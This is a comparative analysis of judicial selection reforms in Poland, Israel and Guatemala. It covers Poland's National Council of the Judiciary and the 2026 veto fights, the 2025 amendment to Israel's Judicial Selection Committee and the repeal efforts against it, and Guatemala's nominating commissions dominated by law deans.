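Neither reading is absurd, since the drafters could also have written "by judges" and did not. The Constitutional Tribunal, Poland's constitutional court, had supported the critics' reading in 2007. It took the government's side in June 2017, but by then its own membership was in dispute. European Pravda's *Як політична боротьба у Польщі паралізувала Конституційний суд* (2026) recounts that the dispute began in 2015, when the outgoing Sejm elected five Tribunal judges, some for seats that would fall vacant only after the election. PiS won the election, cancelled all five choices and elected five judges of its own. The Tribunal then held that three of the original five had been lawfully elected, but PiS did not accept the ruling. The 2017 panel included judges whom PiS had put in those disputed seats.

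The Hungarian rule at least specified who voted. Poland's constitution fixed the number of judges on the National Council but let a simple majority in parliament decide who elected them, which mattered more than the number.

### The government's case and the replies

The government's best evidence concerned the old elections. Different groups of courts had always elected the 15 members separately. Assemblies of representatives from the regional and district courts elected eight, the courts of appeal, the administrative courts and the Supreme Court elected two each, and the military courts elected one. About 500 appeal judges therefore had one seat for every 250 of them, while some 9,000 regional and district judges had one for every 1,125. District judges made up more than two thirds of the judiciary, but only one of them sat on the National Council when the White Paper appeared. Regional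 judges' representatives had complained about the system in 2014, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2017 that it treated judges unequally.

ODIHR agreed that the National Council should represent judges from all levels of the courts more proportionately. Parliament could have achieved this through an ordinary law that kept election by peers, using either one ballot in which every judge's vote counted equally or reserved seats for district judges. In 2018 the Sejm elected many district judges but nobody from the Supreme Court, so the Council still did not represent all levels proportionately.

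The government also argued that Polish judges had looked after their own interests. It gave examples of the old National Council favouring insiders and quoted the Venice Commission's warnings about judges dominating councils in other countries. In Ukraine, for instance, the Commission had thought that 11 judges on a council of 15 were too many. The government accused the Commission of double standards for leaving such warnings out of its December 2017 opinion on Poland.

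Those warnings concerned the share of seats that judges hold. Poland's constitution fixes that share at 17 of 25, so the reform did not address the problem the Commission had described. In its opinion on Poland, the Commission recommended that judges keep electing the 15 members. It expected the new method to produce a council dominated by political nominees, even if opposition parliamentary clubs won some of the seats.

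The White Paper's international comparisons have a similar flaw. Judges hold five of 11 seats on Denmark's council, six of 22 on France's and eight of 17 on Portugal's, and Danes trust their courts more than people in any other European Union country trust theirs. But a country can give judges a minority of seats and still let judges choose who fills them, as France does. Germany has no such council, and politicians play a large part in choosing its judges. However, ministers from the 16 states make up half of the committee that selects judges for the highest federal courts, and different parties govern different states, so no single majority in the federal parliament controls the committee.

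Spain's system was the closest match, and the Polish government relied on it heavily, but Spanish law doesn't allow a lower majority if the required one isn't reached. ODIHR noted that international bodies had criticised the Spanish model too.

The White Paper also argues that it does not matter who chooses the members, as long as nobody can remove or pressure them afterwards. The government points out that the Sejm elects the ombudsman and the head of the state audit office, and that nobody calls them dependent on parliament. It adds that politicians have no means of influencing judges once they are appointed.

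This argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint about judges protecting judges. If members stop caring who elected them once they are in office, judges elected by other judges should not favour their colleagues, and changing who elects them would not help. The government also wrote that the public should have a say, through the Sejm, in "how judicial staff is formed", which makes sense only if the choice of members affects whom they nominate. Protection from dismissal does not help much if the Sejm has already chosen people who agree with it. The Sejm could also influence members through re-election, since they could serve a second term, and in 2022 it re-elected most of those it had chosen in 2018.

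In 2017 ODIHR objected that the bill would give the legislature decisive influence over a body whose main purpose is to protect the courts' independence, and it advised Poland to drop the bill. The government answered, correctly, that ODIHR had reviewed a draft that never took effect. That draft would have split the National Council into two assemblies, one of them consisting mostly of politicians and their appointees. That assembly could have blocked any judge's appointment unless all 17 judges on the National Council voted to overrule it. Dropping the two assemblies was a significant change, but the final law still had the Sejm elect the 15 judges, which was ODIHR's central objection.

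### Eight years of appointments

The 2017 law also ended the sitting judges' terms on the National Council early, so the Sejm could fill all 15 of their places at once. The courts changed more slowly, because the new members had to wait for posts to fall vacant. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Neosędziowie mają stracić stanowiska. Senat przyjął ustawę praworządnościową* (2026), about 3,300 judges and assessors (junior judges on probation) were appointed through the changed National Council between 2018 and 2025. Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) gives a figure of around 3,000 judges.

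Either number is close to a third of the judiciary's size in 2016, although some of these people were already judges who were promoted. The appointees are also spread unevenly across courts. Marek Antas, a judge who heads an association of graduates of the national judicial training school, told Rzeczpospolita (*Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta*, 2026) that judges appointed after 2017 hold up to 90 per cent of the posts in some courts. He was arguing against removing them, but large concentrations are plausible in courts that recruited heavily.

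The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that the changed National Council was no longer independent of the legislature and the executive, and the EU's Court of Justice has also questioned its independence. Poland's Supreme Court called the Council dependent on the executive in 2019 and found in 2022 that it no longer matched the body described in the constitution.

Because of these rulings, a litigant who loses before one of the contested judges may be able to argue that no lawful court heard the case. Changing the selectors did not have this effect in Hungary. The argument can apply even to a competent, impartial judge, because the flaw is in her appointment rather than her conduct. ODIHR's *Final Opinion on the Act Introducing Amendments to the Act* (2024) described a cycle in which the National Council kept making doubtful appointments and litigants kept challenging them. The number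 of contested judges grew with each year of delay.

### The repeal that presidents blocked

A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December 2023. In July 2024 parliament passed an act that would have restored election by peers and ended the terms of the judges the Sejm had elected to the Council.

ODIHR supported it, with reservations. It warned that a government which invokes exceptional circumstances to remove council members invites the next government to do the same. It thought this removal was justified as a single exception, because the European courts' rulings left no other way to restore the National Council's independence. It was more doubtful about a rule barring judges appointed or promoted through the changed National Council from standing for election, and suggested letting those who were already judges before March 2018 stand.

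President Duda sent the act to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it, and it did not take effect. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, elected in 2025 with PiS's support, vetoed a second bill that would have changed how the National Council is elected. The coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed in the Sejm to override a veto, as Deutschlandfunk's *Polens Präsident Nawrocki blockiert Lockerung des Abtreibungsrechts mit Veto* (2026) noted about another vetoed law.

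Repealing the 2017 law required a simple majority and a sympathetic president, just as passing it had. PiS had both in 2017, but its successors had only the majority. An ordinary law can therefore be easy to pass and hard to reverse, depending on who is president, and this made the selection rule better protected after the change than before.

### The election of May 2026

The terms of the judges elected in 2022 were due to end in May 2026. By waiting until then, the coalition could avoid removing anyone, but unless it could change the law, the Sejm would have to elect their successors too. In February the Sejm passed a resolution promising to take account of a general and open vote among judges, an approach Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek called "plan B". Assemblies of judges across the country then voted on the candidates, and the judges' associations Iustitia and Themis supported many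 of those who did well.

On 12 May a Sejm committee settled the list of 15 candidates. Thirteen had the support of judges' assemblies and were put forward by the coalition's clubs. Because the law guaranteed each club a place on the list, the committee also had to include Łukasz Piebiak, a former deputy justice minister put forward by PiS, and Łukasz Zawadzki, put forward by the far-right Konfederacja. The judges' vote could therefore guide the choice of at most 13 members. The coalition could fill all 13 places because its parties sat as several clubs, each of which could put forward up to nine candidates.

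The same day, the Constitutional Tribunal ordered the Sejm to hold off until the Tribunal had considered a request from PiS to review the rules on the National Council. PiS complained that the rules reduced the Sejm to a "notary" for decisions that judges had already made, according to Dziennik.pl, a news site. Under the law, outgoing members of the National Council stay in office until new ones take over, as in Spain, so obeying the order would have kept the members from the PiS years in place.

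The speaker of the Sejm treated the election as lawful and went ahead with it. The coalition had for years refused to recognise or publish the Tribunal's rulings, arguing that judges in the disputed seats still took part in its work. In March 2026 the coalition had tried to fill six vacancies on the Tribunal, but Nawrocki would swear in only two of the judges the Sejm elected, European Pravda reports.

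Deputies voted on 15 May, with 235 for, 18 against and five abstaining, according to the daily Rzeczpospolita. PiS deputies stayed away. The list needed three fifths of the 258 votes, or 155, so it passed on the first ballot. Had all 460 deputies voted, the threshold would have been 276, and the coalition would have fallen short. It would then have needed 231 votes in a second ballot, and it had 235. The boycott therefore made a second ballot unnecessary but probably did not change the outcome.

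Michał Wójcik of PiS accused the coalition of hypocrisy for using a law it had spent years condemning. He also warned that ignoring the Tribunal's order could have legal consequences, including criminal ones. The speaker, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, replied that if PiS did not vote, there would be no votes against. The coalition also answered that judges had now chosen the candidates and the Sejm was only confirming their choice, which removed the basic flaw in the old National Council. PiS called this "judgeocracy" and said citizens should have more influence over the courts through the deputies they elect.

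Wójcik had a point about the law. The political branches still choose 23 of the 25 members, and the next majority can ignore judges' votes without changing the law, because this Sejm promised to respect them only in a resolution. But how a majority uses its power also matters. In 2018 the parliamentary clubs picked from a small field of candidates whom few judges had endorsed, whereas in 2026 the coalition let judges make most of the choice, which the 2017 law permitted but did not require.

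The new members met for the first time on 11 June. Siedlecka (2026) reports in *Najłatwiejsze zadania nowa KRS wykonała. Teraz będzie już trudniej* that Piebiak and Zawadzki voted against the resolutions. The 2017 law had cut short the terms of both the National Council's new chairman, Dariusz Zawistowski, and Żurek, who now sits on the Council as justice minister.

In its first 100 days the new National Council adopted 143 resolutions on individual judges, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026). Of these, 81 let judges stay on after the normal retirement age of 65. The previous members had approved 15 of the 24 such requests they considered between January and May, and 37 of 103 in 2025. The new National Council also withdrew seven applications its predecessor had made to the Constitutional Tribunal and 13 appeals against disciplinary rulings in judges' favour.

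### The judges already in office

The judges whom the previous National Council nominated hold permanent posts that the constitution protects. Restoring the old selectors therefore changes the courts as slowly as replacing those selectors did, unless the government also removes judges.

ODIHR had warned in 2024 against removing all the contested judges together. It advised Poland to reconsider the Supreme Court appointments, which the European courts had criticized most strongly, but said a reformed National Council could simply confirm people in their first judicial posts. For the other judges, it allowed different solutions, with a right to appeal to a court. It also accepted that some flawed appointments might need to stand because so much time had passed.

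The law that the Sejm passed on 22 October 2026 followed parts of this advice. It would have cancelled the National Council's nominations from March 2018 to May 2026 and declared the posts vacant. Promoted judges would have returned to their former posts, and others generally to their former professions, while the new National Council held fresh competitions. The promoted judges could have kept working in their current courts in the meantime. The law made an exception for judges at the start of their careers. It would also have abolished the Supreme Court chamber responsible for extraordinary appeals and public affairs, and allowed parties to reopen cases only in limited circumstances.

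The Sejm passed the bill by 231 votes to 200, with six abstentions, according to TVN24's *Ustawa praworządnościowa przyjęta. Ma uporządkować status sędziów*. The coalition expected a veto, but Deputy Justice Minister Dariusz Mazur said the law was worth attempting so that nobody could later claim the government had never tried to solve the problem. The Senate approved it without amendments on 6 November, by 63 votes to 32, and Nawrocki vetoed it on 30 November.

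Nawrocki rejected any division of judges into "better and worse". TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek* reports his argument that the constitution gives the president the power to appoint judges and protects them from removal, so parliament could not undo thousands of appointments with an ordinary law. In 2018 the government had said there was no need to worry about who selected judges because they were protected from removal, but by 2026 that protection was the main obstacle to correcting the selection.

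The objection has some force even for people who think the 2017 law was unconstitutional. If one majority can empty thousands of judicial posts because it considers the selecting body unlawful, another majority may make the same claim about the National Council elected in 2026, whose members the Sejm also chose. But leaving every judge in place rewards a government for changing the selectors quickly and making as many appointments as it can. ODIHR's sorting of judges by type of post is meant to limit both risks, but it requires a law, which needs either the president's signature or a three-fifths majority in the Sejm.

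Judges disagree about the veto. Antas welcomed it because the law might have paralysed courts that depend on recent appointees. Jacek Tylewicz, spokesman for Themis, called it disastrous because it would let litigants keep challenging those judges' rulings. In a statement quoted in Interia's *Prezydent zawetował ustawę praworządnościową, Żurek komentuje*, Żurek said the European Court of Human Rights has resumed work on more than 1,600 Polish cases arising from PiS's changes to the courts. Rzeczpospolita puts the possible compensation at up to 200 million złoty.

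The president also keeps powers over the contested judges' careers. OKO.press, an outlet critical of him, reported in *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026) that he named more of them to important Supreme Court posts at the time of the veto.

Żurek says he has another plan but will not describe it until he starts to carry it out. Tylewicz sees a ruling by the Constitutional Tribunal as the only effective route left during this parliament. In May the Tribunal was ordering the Sejm to wait, so that route looked closed. Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026) reports that government-backed judges had taken over the Tribunal by November. A ruling could now avoid the president's veto, but PiS would have the same reason to reject the Tribunal's authority that the coalition gave for years.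 For now, the judges nominated between 2018 and 2026 continue to hear cases, and the new National Council fills posts as they become vacant.

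## Seats and vetoes on Israel's Judicial Selection Committee

A mixed selecting body has members from several groups, such as judges, politicians and practising lawyers, and each group chooses its own. This is meant to stop any one group from making an appointment alone. Poland's National Council still includes judges and politicians, but the Sejm now chooses most members of both groups. Israel's Judicial Selection Committee, which selects every judge from the magistrates' courts to the Supreme Court, has been a mixed body since 1953.

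In March 2025 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, changed two of the committee's nine seats and its voting rule. The judges lost their power to block Supreme Court appointments, and the opposition gained that power. The new rules took effect only after the October 2026 election, by which time the parties that wrote them had lost their majority.

### Nine seats and seven votes

Before the change, the committee consisted of three Supreme Court justices, including the court's president; two ministers, including the justice minister, who convenes the committee; two members of the Knesset; and two representatives of the Israel Bar Association. Under the Courts Law, the Knesset elected its two members by secret ballot. One usually came from the coalition and one from the opposition, by tradition rather than by law.

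Lower-court judges needed a simple majority, while a Supreme Court judge needed seven of the nine votes. Gideon Sa'ar sponsored the bill for this special majority as an opposition politician, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 610 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2008). Before that requirement, the three justices and the two Bar representatives could appoint a Supreme Court judge without any politician's vote. Sa'ar later became foreign minister and helped write the law that abolished the seven-vote requirement.

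Appointing a Supreme Court judge required seven of the committee's nine votes, so any three members could block a candidate. The three justices could do this by voting together, and the coalition could do it if it held both ministers' seats and one of the Knesset's seats. The two Bar representatives needed one ally, and the opposition's one member needed two. Every appointment therefore needed at least one vote from the justices and at least one from the coalition, but none from the opposition.

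Five of the nine members were legal professionals. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem, defends this balance in *Ministers Levin and Saar's Proposed Changes to the Judicial Selection Committee* because most of the courts' work does not involve constitutional questions.

### What the amendment changed

The first version of the change, proposed in 2023 by Justice Minister Yariv Levin and Simcha Rothman, who chaired the Knesset's constitution committee, went much further. According to Globes' *Coalition softens changes to judicial appointments method*, a revised draft would have given the coalition six of 11 seats and let six votes fill the next two Supreme Court vacancies, so the coalition could have filled both alone. The bill stalled in March 2023 amid mass protests.

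The official text of the 2025 bill shows that it was legally the earlier bill with new contents. The constitution committee took it up again that January, just after Levin and Sa'ar had presented the new contents as a compromise. The Knesset passed it on 27 March 2025 by 67 votes to one, after the opposition had walked out.

The law replaced the two Bar representatives with two lawyers qualified to sit on the Supreme Court, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. The Jerusalem Post reported that appointing a Supreme Court judge would now require five votes, including at least one from the coalition and one from the opposition. International IDEA's *New law expands elected officials' control over judicial appointments* (2025) counts six political appointees on the new committee, up from four.

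| Group | Votes before | Could block a Supreme Court judge alone? | Votes after | Can block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justices | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| Coalition | 3 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Opposition | 1 | No | 2 | Yes |
| Bar Association | 2 | No | 0 | No seats |

If all three justices now vote against a candidate, the six political members can still provide the five votes needed. If both opposition members refuse, nobody can be appointed to the Supreme Court, however the other seven vote. The coalition can also block anyone by voting together, but it is unclear from press summaries of the law whether a minister's vote counts as the coalition's consent. If it does, all four coalition members must refuse to block a candidate, and if it does not, only the coalition's legislator and its lawyer must refuse.

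Any other blocking group needs five members, including at least one justice. So the justices still have some influence when the politicians are divided, but they need two allies to block an appointment.

The law gave the opposition a new veto. The coalition already had one through its three votes, so although reports usually say that the law gave both sides a veto, it mainly protected the coalition's against a change in the numbers. The coalition also became the only group that can appoint a Supreme Court judge with a single outside vote. It needs the vote of one of the two opposition members and can approach whichever is more willing, much as Fidesz approached LMP in 2016.

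The justices lost their veto because the Knesset lowered the threshold from seven votes to five. If it had replaced the Bar representatives but kept the old threshold, the six political members would still have needed a justice's vote. The politicians could appoint judges without the justices because they had also gained two seats. If the Knesset had kept the Bar representatives and only lowered the threshold, the justices and the Bar could have appointed judges without any politician, as they could before 2008. The opposition's veto came from the requirement of consent, since its two votes could not have blocked an appointment under a simple majority.

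### Lower courts and deadlock

Appointing a lower-court judge now requires a majority that includes at least one member from the coalition, one from the opposition and one justice, so each of these three groups has a veto. Karmel points out in *Knesset backs repeal of law politicizing the selection of judges* that no group had a veto over these appointments before.

The justices probably lost power from this change, although they formally gained some. They used to be able to appoint lower-court judges with the Bar's two votes, and now they can only block appointments. The change also affects far more people than the Supreme Court rule does. A magistrate who hopes to join a district court and a district judge who hopes to join the Supreme Court will both need votes from the coalition and the opposition.

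The law has a procedure for breaking deadlock only for Supreme Court appointments. According to Globes' *Knesset passes Judicial Selection Law* (2025), it applies when two seats are vacant and one of them has been empty for at least a year. The coalition and the opposition then each name three candidates, and each side has to accept one from the other's list. The justices take part in the choice, but the politicians draw up the lists. The justice minister may use the procedure only once in each Knesset term.

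Each side is therefore certain to get one of its own three candidates onto the court. The Israel Democracy Institute objects that this would give both sides a reason to nominate their most extreme candidates. This seems right, since a side that names three equally partisan lawyers leaves its opponents no moderate to pick. A side that prefers a loyal judge to a compromise candidate can also refuse every deal for a year and wait for the lists. The procedure can be used only once per term, which limits the damage to two of the court's 15 seats at a time.

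### The democratic argument

The case for the amendment is that the Supreme Court decides political questions, that people who decide such questions should answer to voters, and that elected politicians are the right people to link judges to voters.

Levin made the first claim on the night the law passed, saying that the Supreme Court had "effectively nullified the Knesset" over several decades. JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee* reports that Yitzhak Bert, a lawyer representing the Knesset, made a milder version of the claim in court in 2026. He argued that judges had become more involved in major public disputes, so elected officials needed more influence over who the judges were.

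The Israel Democracy Institute replies that only 321 Supreme Court proceedings from 1995 to 2017 concerned the review of legislation, about 14 a year. The court handled 9,000 to 10,000 other proceedings every year, mostly civil, criminal and administrative cases. But the number of cases is a weak guide to their importance. The court has struck down a change to one of the Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's constitution, and that ruling mattered more to Israeli politics than thousands of ordinary appeals. The first claim is therefore true of a small and important part of the Supreme Court's work, but it is a poor reason to give politicians vetoes over magistrates, who mostly deal with petty crime and small civil claims.

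Rothman has been the main advocate of the second claim. He argued that "No authority should appoint itself" in a statement in AFSI's *Rothman Announces Crucial Step*. In 2026 he called it "inconceivable that judges should have a veto over who joins them".

On the old committee, the justices had three of the seven votes needed to appoint someone to the Supreme Court, so they could not fill seats alone. They and the coalition could block each other's candidates. Still, a veto that sitting judges always hold can shape a court even if they never get their first choice, because they can reject one kind of candidate for decades while justice ministers change with the government. Levin had a recent grievance of this sort. The Jerusalem Post mentions that his candidates for the Supreme Court, Aviad Bakshi and Rafi Biton, had been blocked. Bakshi had headed the legal department of the Kohelet Forum,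 a think tank that supported the judicial reform.

A more serious objection is that judges sometimes have to rule against elected politicians. The Israel Democracy Institute stresses that Israel has no second chamber, no federal states and no separately elected president with executive power, which leaves the courts as almost the only check on a government. Supporters of the law can answer that politicians who choose a judge do not control her, because she keeps her post even if she displeases them. This answer is good for the Supreme Court, where the only promotion left is to the court's presidency, but weaker for the lower courts. The Institute gives the example of a criminal judge who hesitates to convict a minister because the minister's party could veto her promotion.

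The third claim is about who should speak for the voters. Levin said the law would end a "member-brings-member system" and stop the conflicts of interest that came with the Bar's seats (Benson, 2025, *Knesset Gives Government Greater Control Over Judicial Appointments*). Lawyers on the committee might have to argue cases before judges they had helped choose. Sa'ar called the amendment "an evolutionary and balanced change". He and Levin argued that it also answered the fear of a government takeover, because no coalition could appoint a judge without the opposition.

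Israel's change gave the main opposition a veto, unlike Hungary's in 2010 and Poland's in 2017. A government that wanted to fill the court with its own supporters would have chosen something closer to the 2023 draft.

Critics doubt that politicians from two sides choose judges better than politicians from one. Karin Elharar and Yoav Segalovich, two opposition legislators who challenged the law in court, argued that politicians would pick judges for "ideology and loyalty rather than professionalism". Requiring both sides' consent does not prevent this if they divide the appointments between them, as Spain's two main parties did with the seats on the judicial council.

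The argument also doesn't justify denying the justices any veto over Supreme Court appointments. The same law requires at least one justice's vote for every lower-court appointment, and the Knesset could have applied that rule to the Supreme Court too. Rothman could answer that the justices don't sit on the lower courts, so a veto there doesn't let them choose their own colleagues. But the lower-court rule he accepted would have kept both the opposition's consent and some professional control over appointments to the country's most important court.

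### The minister who calls the meetings

A justice minister has only one of the committee's nine votes. But the committee cannot select anyone until the minister convenes it, so the minister can delay selections without the support of any other member.

Levin blocked the committee more than once. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ordered him to convene it, because the system could not stay paralysed. He did so but would not let it choose a new Supreme Court president, and the court had to order that too, according to an article listed on the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Judicial Selection Committee*. The committee chose Isaac Amit in January 2025. Levin called the process unlawful and said he would not work with Amit.

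The committee then did not meet for about a year and a half because, Levin said, there was no broad agreement on the candidates. Many district court posts fell vacant in the meantime, and by June 2026 the Supreme Court had 11 judges instead of 15, according to Globes.

Under the rules then in force, a district judge needed only five of the committee's nine votes. The coalition had three, so Levin might well have lost a vote. By waiting for broad agreement before he called one, he gave himself a veto over lower-court appointments that the voting rule did not provide.

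On 31 May 2026 a panel of three Supreme Court judges unanimously ordered Levin to publish a list of candidates for the district courts, Israel National News reported. He had to start with Beersheba and Haifa, and had seven days to publish the candidates for those courts. The judges wanted the appointments finished before the election campaign. Levin called the decision illegal and said the judges had taken over the committee. He added that anyone who wanted to set its meeting dates should take off the robe, run for the Knesset and ask for the justice ministry in coalition talks.

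The law gives the minister the job of convening the committee, as Levin said. The dispute was over whether he may decline. If he may, one minister can block every judicial appointment in the country for as long as he stays in office. But a court order is an awkward remedy, because it has judges enforcing a process in which they also vote. It is also slow, and this one covered only the district courts, leaving four Supreme Court seats empty. A rule letting any three members call a meeting would have avoided the problem.

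### The hearing before 11 justices

Six petitions against the amendment reached the Supreme Court, which sits as the High Court of Justice when it hears challenges to the state. The petitioners included civil rights groups, opposition legislators and the Bar Association. All 11 sitting justices heard the petitions on 21 June 2026. The court had already issued a conditional order requiring the Knesset and the government to explain why the law should stand.

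According to the Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul*, the main question was whether the amendment damaged judicial independence and the separation of powers too badly for even a Basic Law to permit. The court could strike the amendment down only on that ground, because it changed a Basic Law. Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara sided with the petitioners. The government's supporters argued that the court should not review a Basic Law at all. Globes noted that the court had struck down a Basic Law amendment only once before, when it overturned a ban on reviewing whether government decisions were reasonable.

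Amit, who presided, was more worried about the next 15 years than the next two or three. Within a year of the election, he said, the court could have two new judges with "chosen by the coalition" and "chosen by the opposition" written on their foreheads. After 15 years, politicians would have chosen the whole bench. Judges chosen by politicians would in time also hold the committee's three judicial seats, because those members come from the Supreme Court.

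Several justices also questioned removing the Bar from the committee. Supporters of the law pointed to corruption allegations in the Bar, and Justice Ofer Grosskopf asked whether politicians should then be removed too, given the corruption among them, some of it proven in court. Channel 13 reported that Amit brought up Efi Naveh, a former head of the Bar, and said Naveh could not have done what he did without the politicians. Justice Dafna Barak-Erez called removing the Bar a "radical" way to prevent conflicts of interest when milder measures were available. These replies weaken the corruption argument but don't address Bert's point that elected officials should have more say because the court now decides more public disputes.

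Critics could accuse the justices of self-interest if they struck down the law, which took away their own colleagues' veto, or of giving in to pressure if they upheld it. News reports up to 1 December 2026 mention no judgment.

### A change that waited for an election

The amendment left the old committee in place until the next Knesset. Supporters cited this delay as evidence of good faith, because the coalition could not use the new rules straight away and did not know whether it would govern after the election. That uncertainty gave it a reason to write rules that protected the opposition.

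But the delay also gave the government a reason to leave posts empty until the law took effect. Under the old rule, a new Supreme Court judge needed at least one justice's vote, but after the election the politicians could fill the same seat without one. Barak-Erez described this reasoning at the hearing, asking why the government would appoint Supreme Court judges now if the law would come into force in a few months. The minister's control over meetings made it easy to wait. Nobody has shown that this was Levin's motive, and he gave a different one.

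Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the election on 27 October 2026. Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, leads the largest opposing bloc. His parties hold 48 seats, and with the Arab parties they have the support of 67 of the Knesset's 120 members, according to Fakti.bg's *The Knesset Takes a Step Toward Repealing Netanyahu's Reform*. That was enough to elect a speaker and start passing bills, but it did not settle who would govern, because some of Eisenkot's allies refuse to form a government with Arab support, as The Straits Times' *Israel Parliament passes key step to overturn Netanyahu's judicial reform* explains. Netanyahu's ministers, including Levin, stayed in office in the meantime.

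The new majority quickly moved to repeal the amendment. Its bill would restore the Bar's two seats and the old voting rules, at least until the parties agree on something else. The bill passed a preliminary vote on 18 November by 63 to 47, Israel National News reported, though The Jewish Press' *Knesset begins reversing Netanyahu government's judicial and media reforms* (2026) gives 62 to 46. A special committee then approved it by nine votes to eight, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset panel advances repeal of law that politicized judicial appointments* (2026). On 30 November the bill passed its first reading in the full Knesset by 60 to 43. A companion bill on the Courts Law passed by 60 to 44, Arutz Sheva reported.

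In 2025 Amir Fuchs, a researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, argued that it was naive to expect later politicians to give up the new rules, because both sides would gain from them. The votes so far count against his prediction, although the new majority is giving up less than it may seem. If Eisenkot forms a government under the 2025 rules, his side will have four votes and will need one from Netanyahu's. Under the old rules it would have three, and the justices and the Bar could supply five more, for a total of eight. Only seven are needed, so a government on good terms with the judges could fill the Supreme Court without the opposition's support, and Netanyahu's parties would lose the veto that their own law gave them.

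Rothman and Levin criticised the repeal mainly for its speed. Levin asked, "Why the hysteria and the haste?" He also said the Bar's return would bring conflicts of interest back to the committee, which he called corruption. The Knesset committee's legal adviser, Gur Bligh, said that making major institutional changes before a new government exists was legal but not the preferred procedure (Rosenberg, 2026, *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government's judicial reforms*). Gilad Kariv, who chairs the special committee, wants to restore the arrangement Israel had for more than 70 years before arguing about improvements. Sa'ar warned that if the majority cut down such moderate changes, "much more radical proposals will follow".

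His warning is plausible because a simple majority can amend this Basic Law in either direction. The compromise that he and Levin presented in January 2025 included limits on passing Basic Laws for short-term political ends, but he said the limits did not have enough support in the coalition. Roy Folkman of Eisenkot's party argued in November that a simple majority should not be able to amend Basic Laws, although his own side began amending them that way the same day.

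The Times of Israel's *Knesset advances bills repealing legislation weakening AG, politicizing judicial selection* reported on 1 December that the repeal needs two more votes in the full Knesset. Eisenkot had until 6 December to form a government, with a customary extension to 20 December. If he fails, President Isaac Herzog is expected to give Netanyahu a chance to form one. The 2025 rules apply to new judicial appointments until the Knesset passes the repeal or the Supreme Court strikes down the amendment.

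## Selectors from outside politics: professional groups, foreign experts and selection by lot

A selecting body protects a court only while the government does not control that body. The usual safeguard is to give some of its seats to people the government did not choose. But somebody has to choose those people too, and a government that cannot control the court or the selecting body can try to control whoever chooses them. This is the regress of selectors, and adding another committee only moves the problem back a step.

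When judges elect the council that nominates judges, the question of who chooses the selectors leads back to the judges themselves. Poland's parliament ended this arrangement with an ordinary law. Other countries have looked for selectors outside politics. Israel reserved two of the nine seats on its judicial selection committee for its Bar until the 2025 amendment removed them. Guatemala relies much more on lawyers and universities, Ukraine brought in foreign experts, and Albania draws its selectors by lot.

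### Guatemala's law deans

Guatemala's constitution requires politicians to fill the country's most important legal offices from lists drawn up by nominating commissions. The president must choose the attorney general, who runs the public prosecution service, from a commission's list of six. Congress elects the Supreme Court every five years from a commission's list of 26, under an article that *Degeneración de la Ley de Comisiones de Postulación* (2025) quotes.

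The attorney general's commission consists of the president of the Supreme Court, the president of the bar association, the president of the bar's honour tribunal and the dean of every law faculty in the country. The drafters presumably expected deans to be hard for a government to control, because universities appoint them. Guatemala had five universities at the time and only four taught law, according to the Wilson Center's *Elección del Fiscal General en Guatemala*. Deans therefore held four of the commission's seven seats.

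CMI Guatemala's *Hugo Rolando Escobar Menaldo, URL* reports that by 2004 the law deans of seven universities were taking part in nominations to Guatemala's Supreme Court. Infobae's *Guatemala* (2026) reports that in 2026 the attorney general's commission passed its main decisions by 14 votes, with one dean absent. Deans hold 12 seats on a commission of 15. Their share had risen from 57 per cent to 80 per cent, so they could now reach a two-thirds majority without anyone else's vote.

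This happened without a constitutional amendment. The rule gives every law faculty a seat, so anyone who can open a faculty can add a vote. A new private university with a few hundred students has the same vote as the old public one. Control over the commission therefore depends partly on whoever licenses universities, an office few people consider part of the justice system.

CICIG, a UN-backed commission that investigated corruption in Guatemala until 2019, thought the licensing was poor. Its presentation on the nominating commissions listed the weakness of the council that supervises private universities and faults in the law faculties' curricula, libraries and graduation requirements (CICIG, 2019). It also described the faculties as representing groups and interests. Bobadilla López (2020), writing in the journal of Guatemala's Constitutional Court, went further and argued that corrupt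 networks had captured universities and were using them as instruments. The growth in the number of law faculties does not prove this by itself, because law is popular and cheap to teach, and some of them would probably have opened anyway.

The commissions that nominate judges have a different formula. Each includes a representative of the university rectors, all the law deans, and as many bar members and as many judges as there are deans. When a mission from the Organization of American States observed the process, each commission had 37 members, according to its *Informe preliminar Misión Guatemala*, which fits one rector and three groups of 12. Opening a law faculty adds three seats to these commissions, compared with one on the attorney general's commission. This is a better design because the deans' share stays at about a third, but the extra seats make the commission larger and harder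 to run.

But giving the bar a third of the seats on each judicial commission raises the value of winning the elections in which lawyers choose its representatives. CICIG complained that the campaigns resembled political elections, with conflicts of interest and permanent competition for the courts. Lawyers who hope to become judges, or who have cases before them, have good reason to pay for such a campaign. Anti-corruption prosecutors later brought a case, known as "Parallel Commissions 2014", about networks of lawyers that had organised to influence that year's choice of Supreme Court and appeal judges. *Informe Comisiones Paralelas* (2020) takes the case as evidence that outsiders with political and economic interests had captured the commissions.

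The appointment of a new attorney general in 2026 was an important test. Consuelo Porras had held the post for eight years, and her prosecutors had tried to have President Bernardo Arévalo's election annulled. Arévalo could replace her when her term ended in May, but only with someone on the commission's list.

There were 48 applicants. The commission argued at length over the interior minister, Marco Antonio Villeda, who did not reach the required 75 points. El Observador's *Elección de Fiscal General 2026-2030* (2026) blames a manoeuvre by the president of the Supreme Court, who chaired the commission, and some of the deans. That is the outlet's interpretation, and keeping a serving minister off the list can also be defended as a way to keep prosecutors independent of the government.

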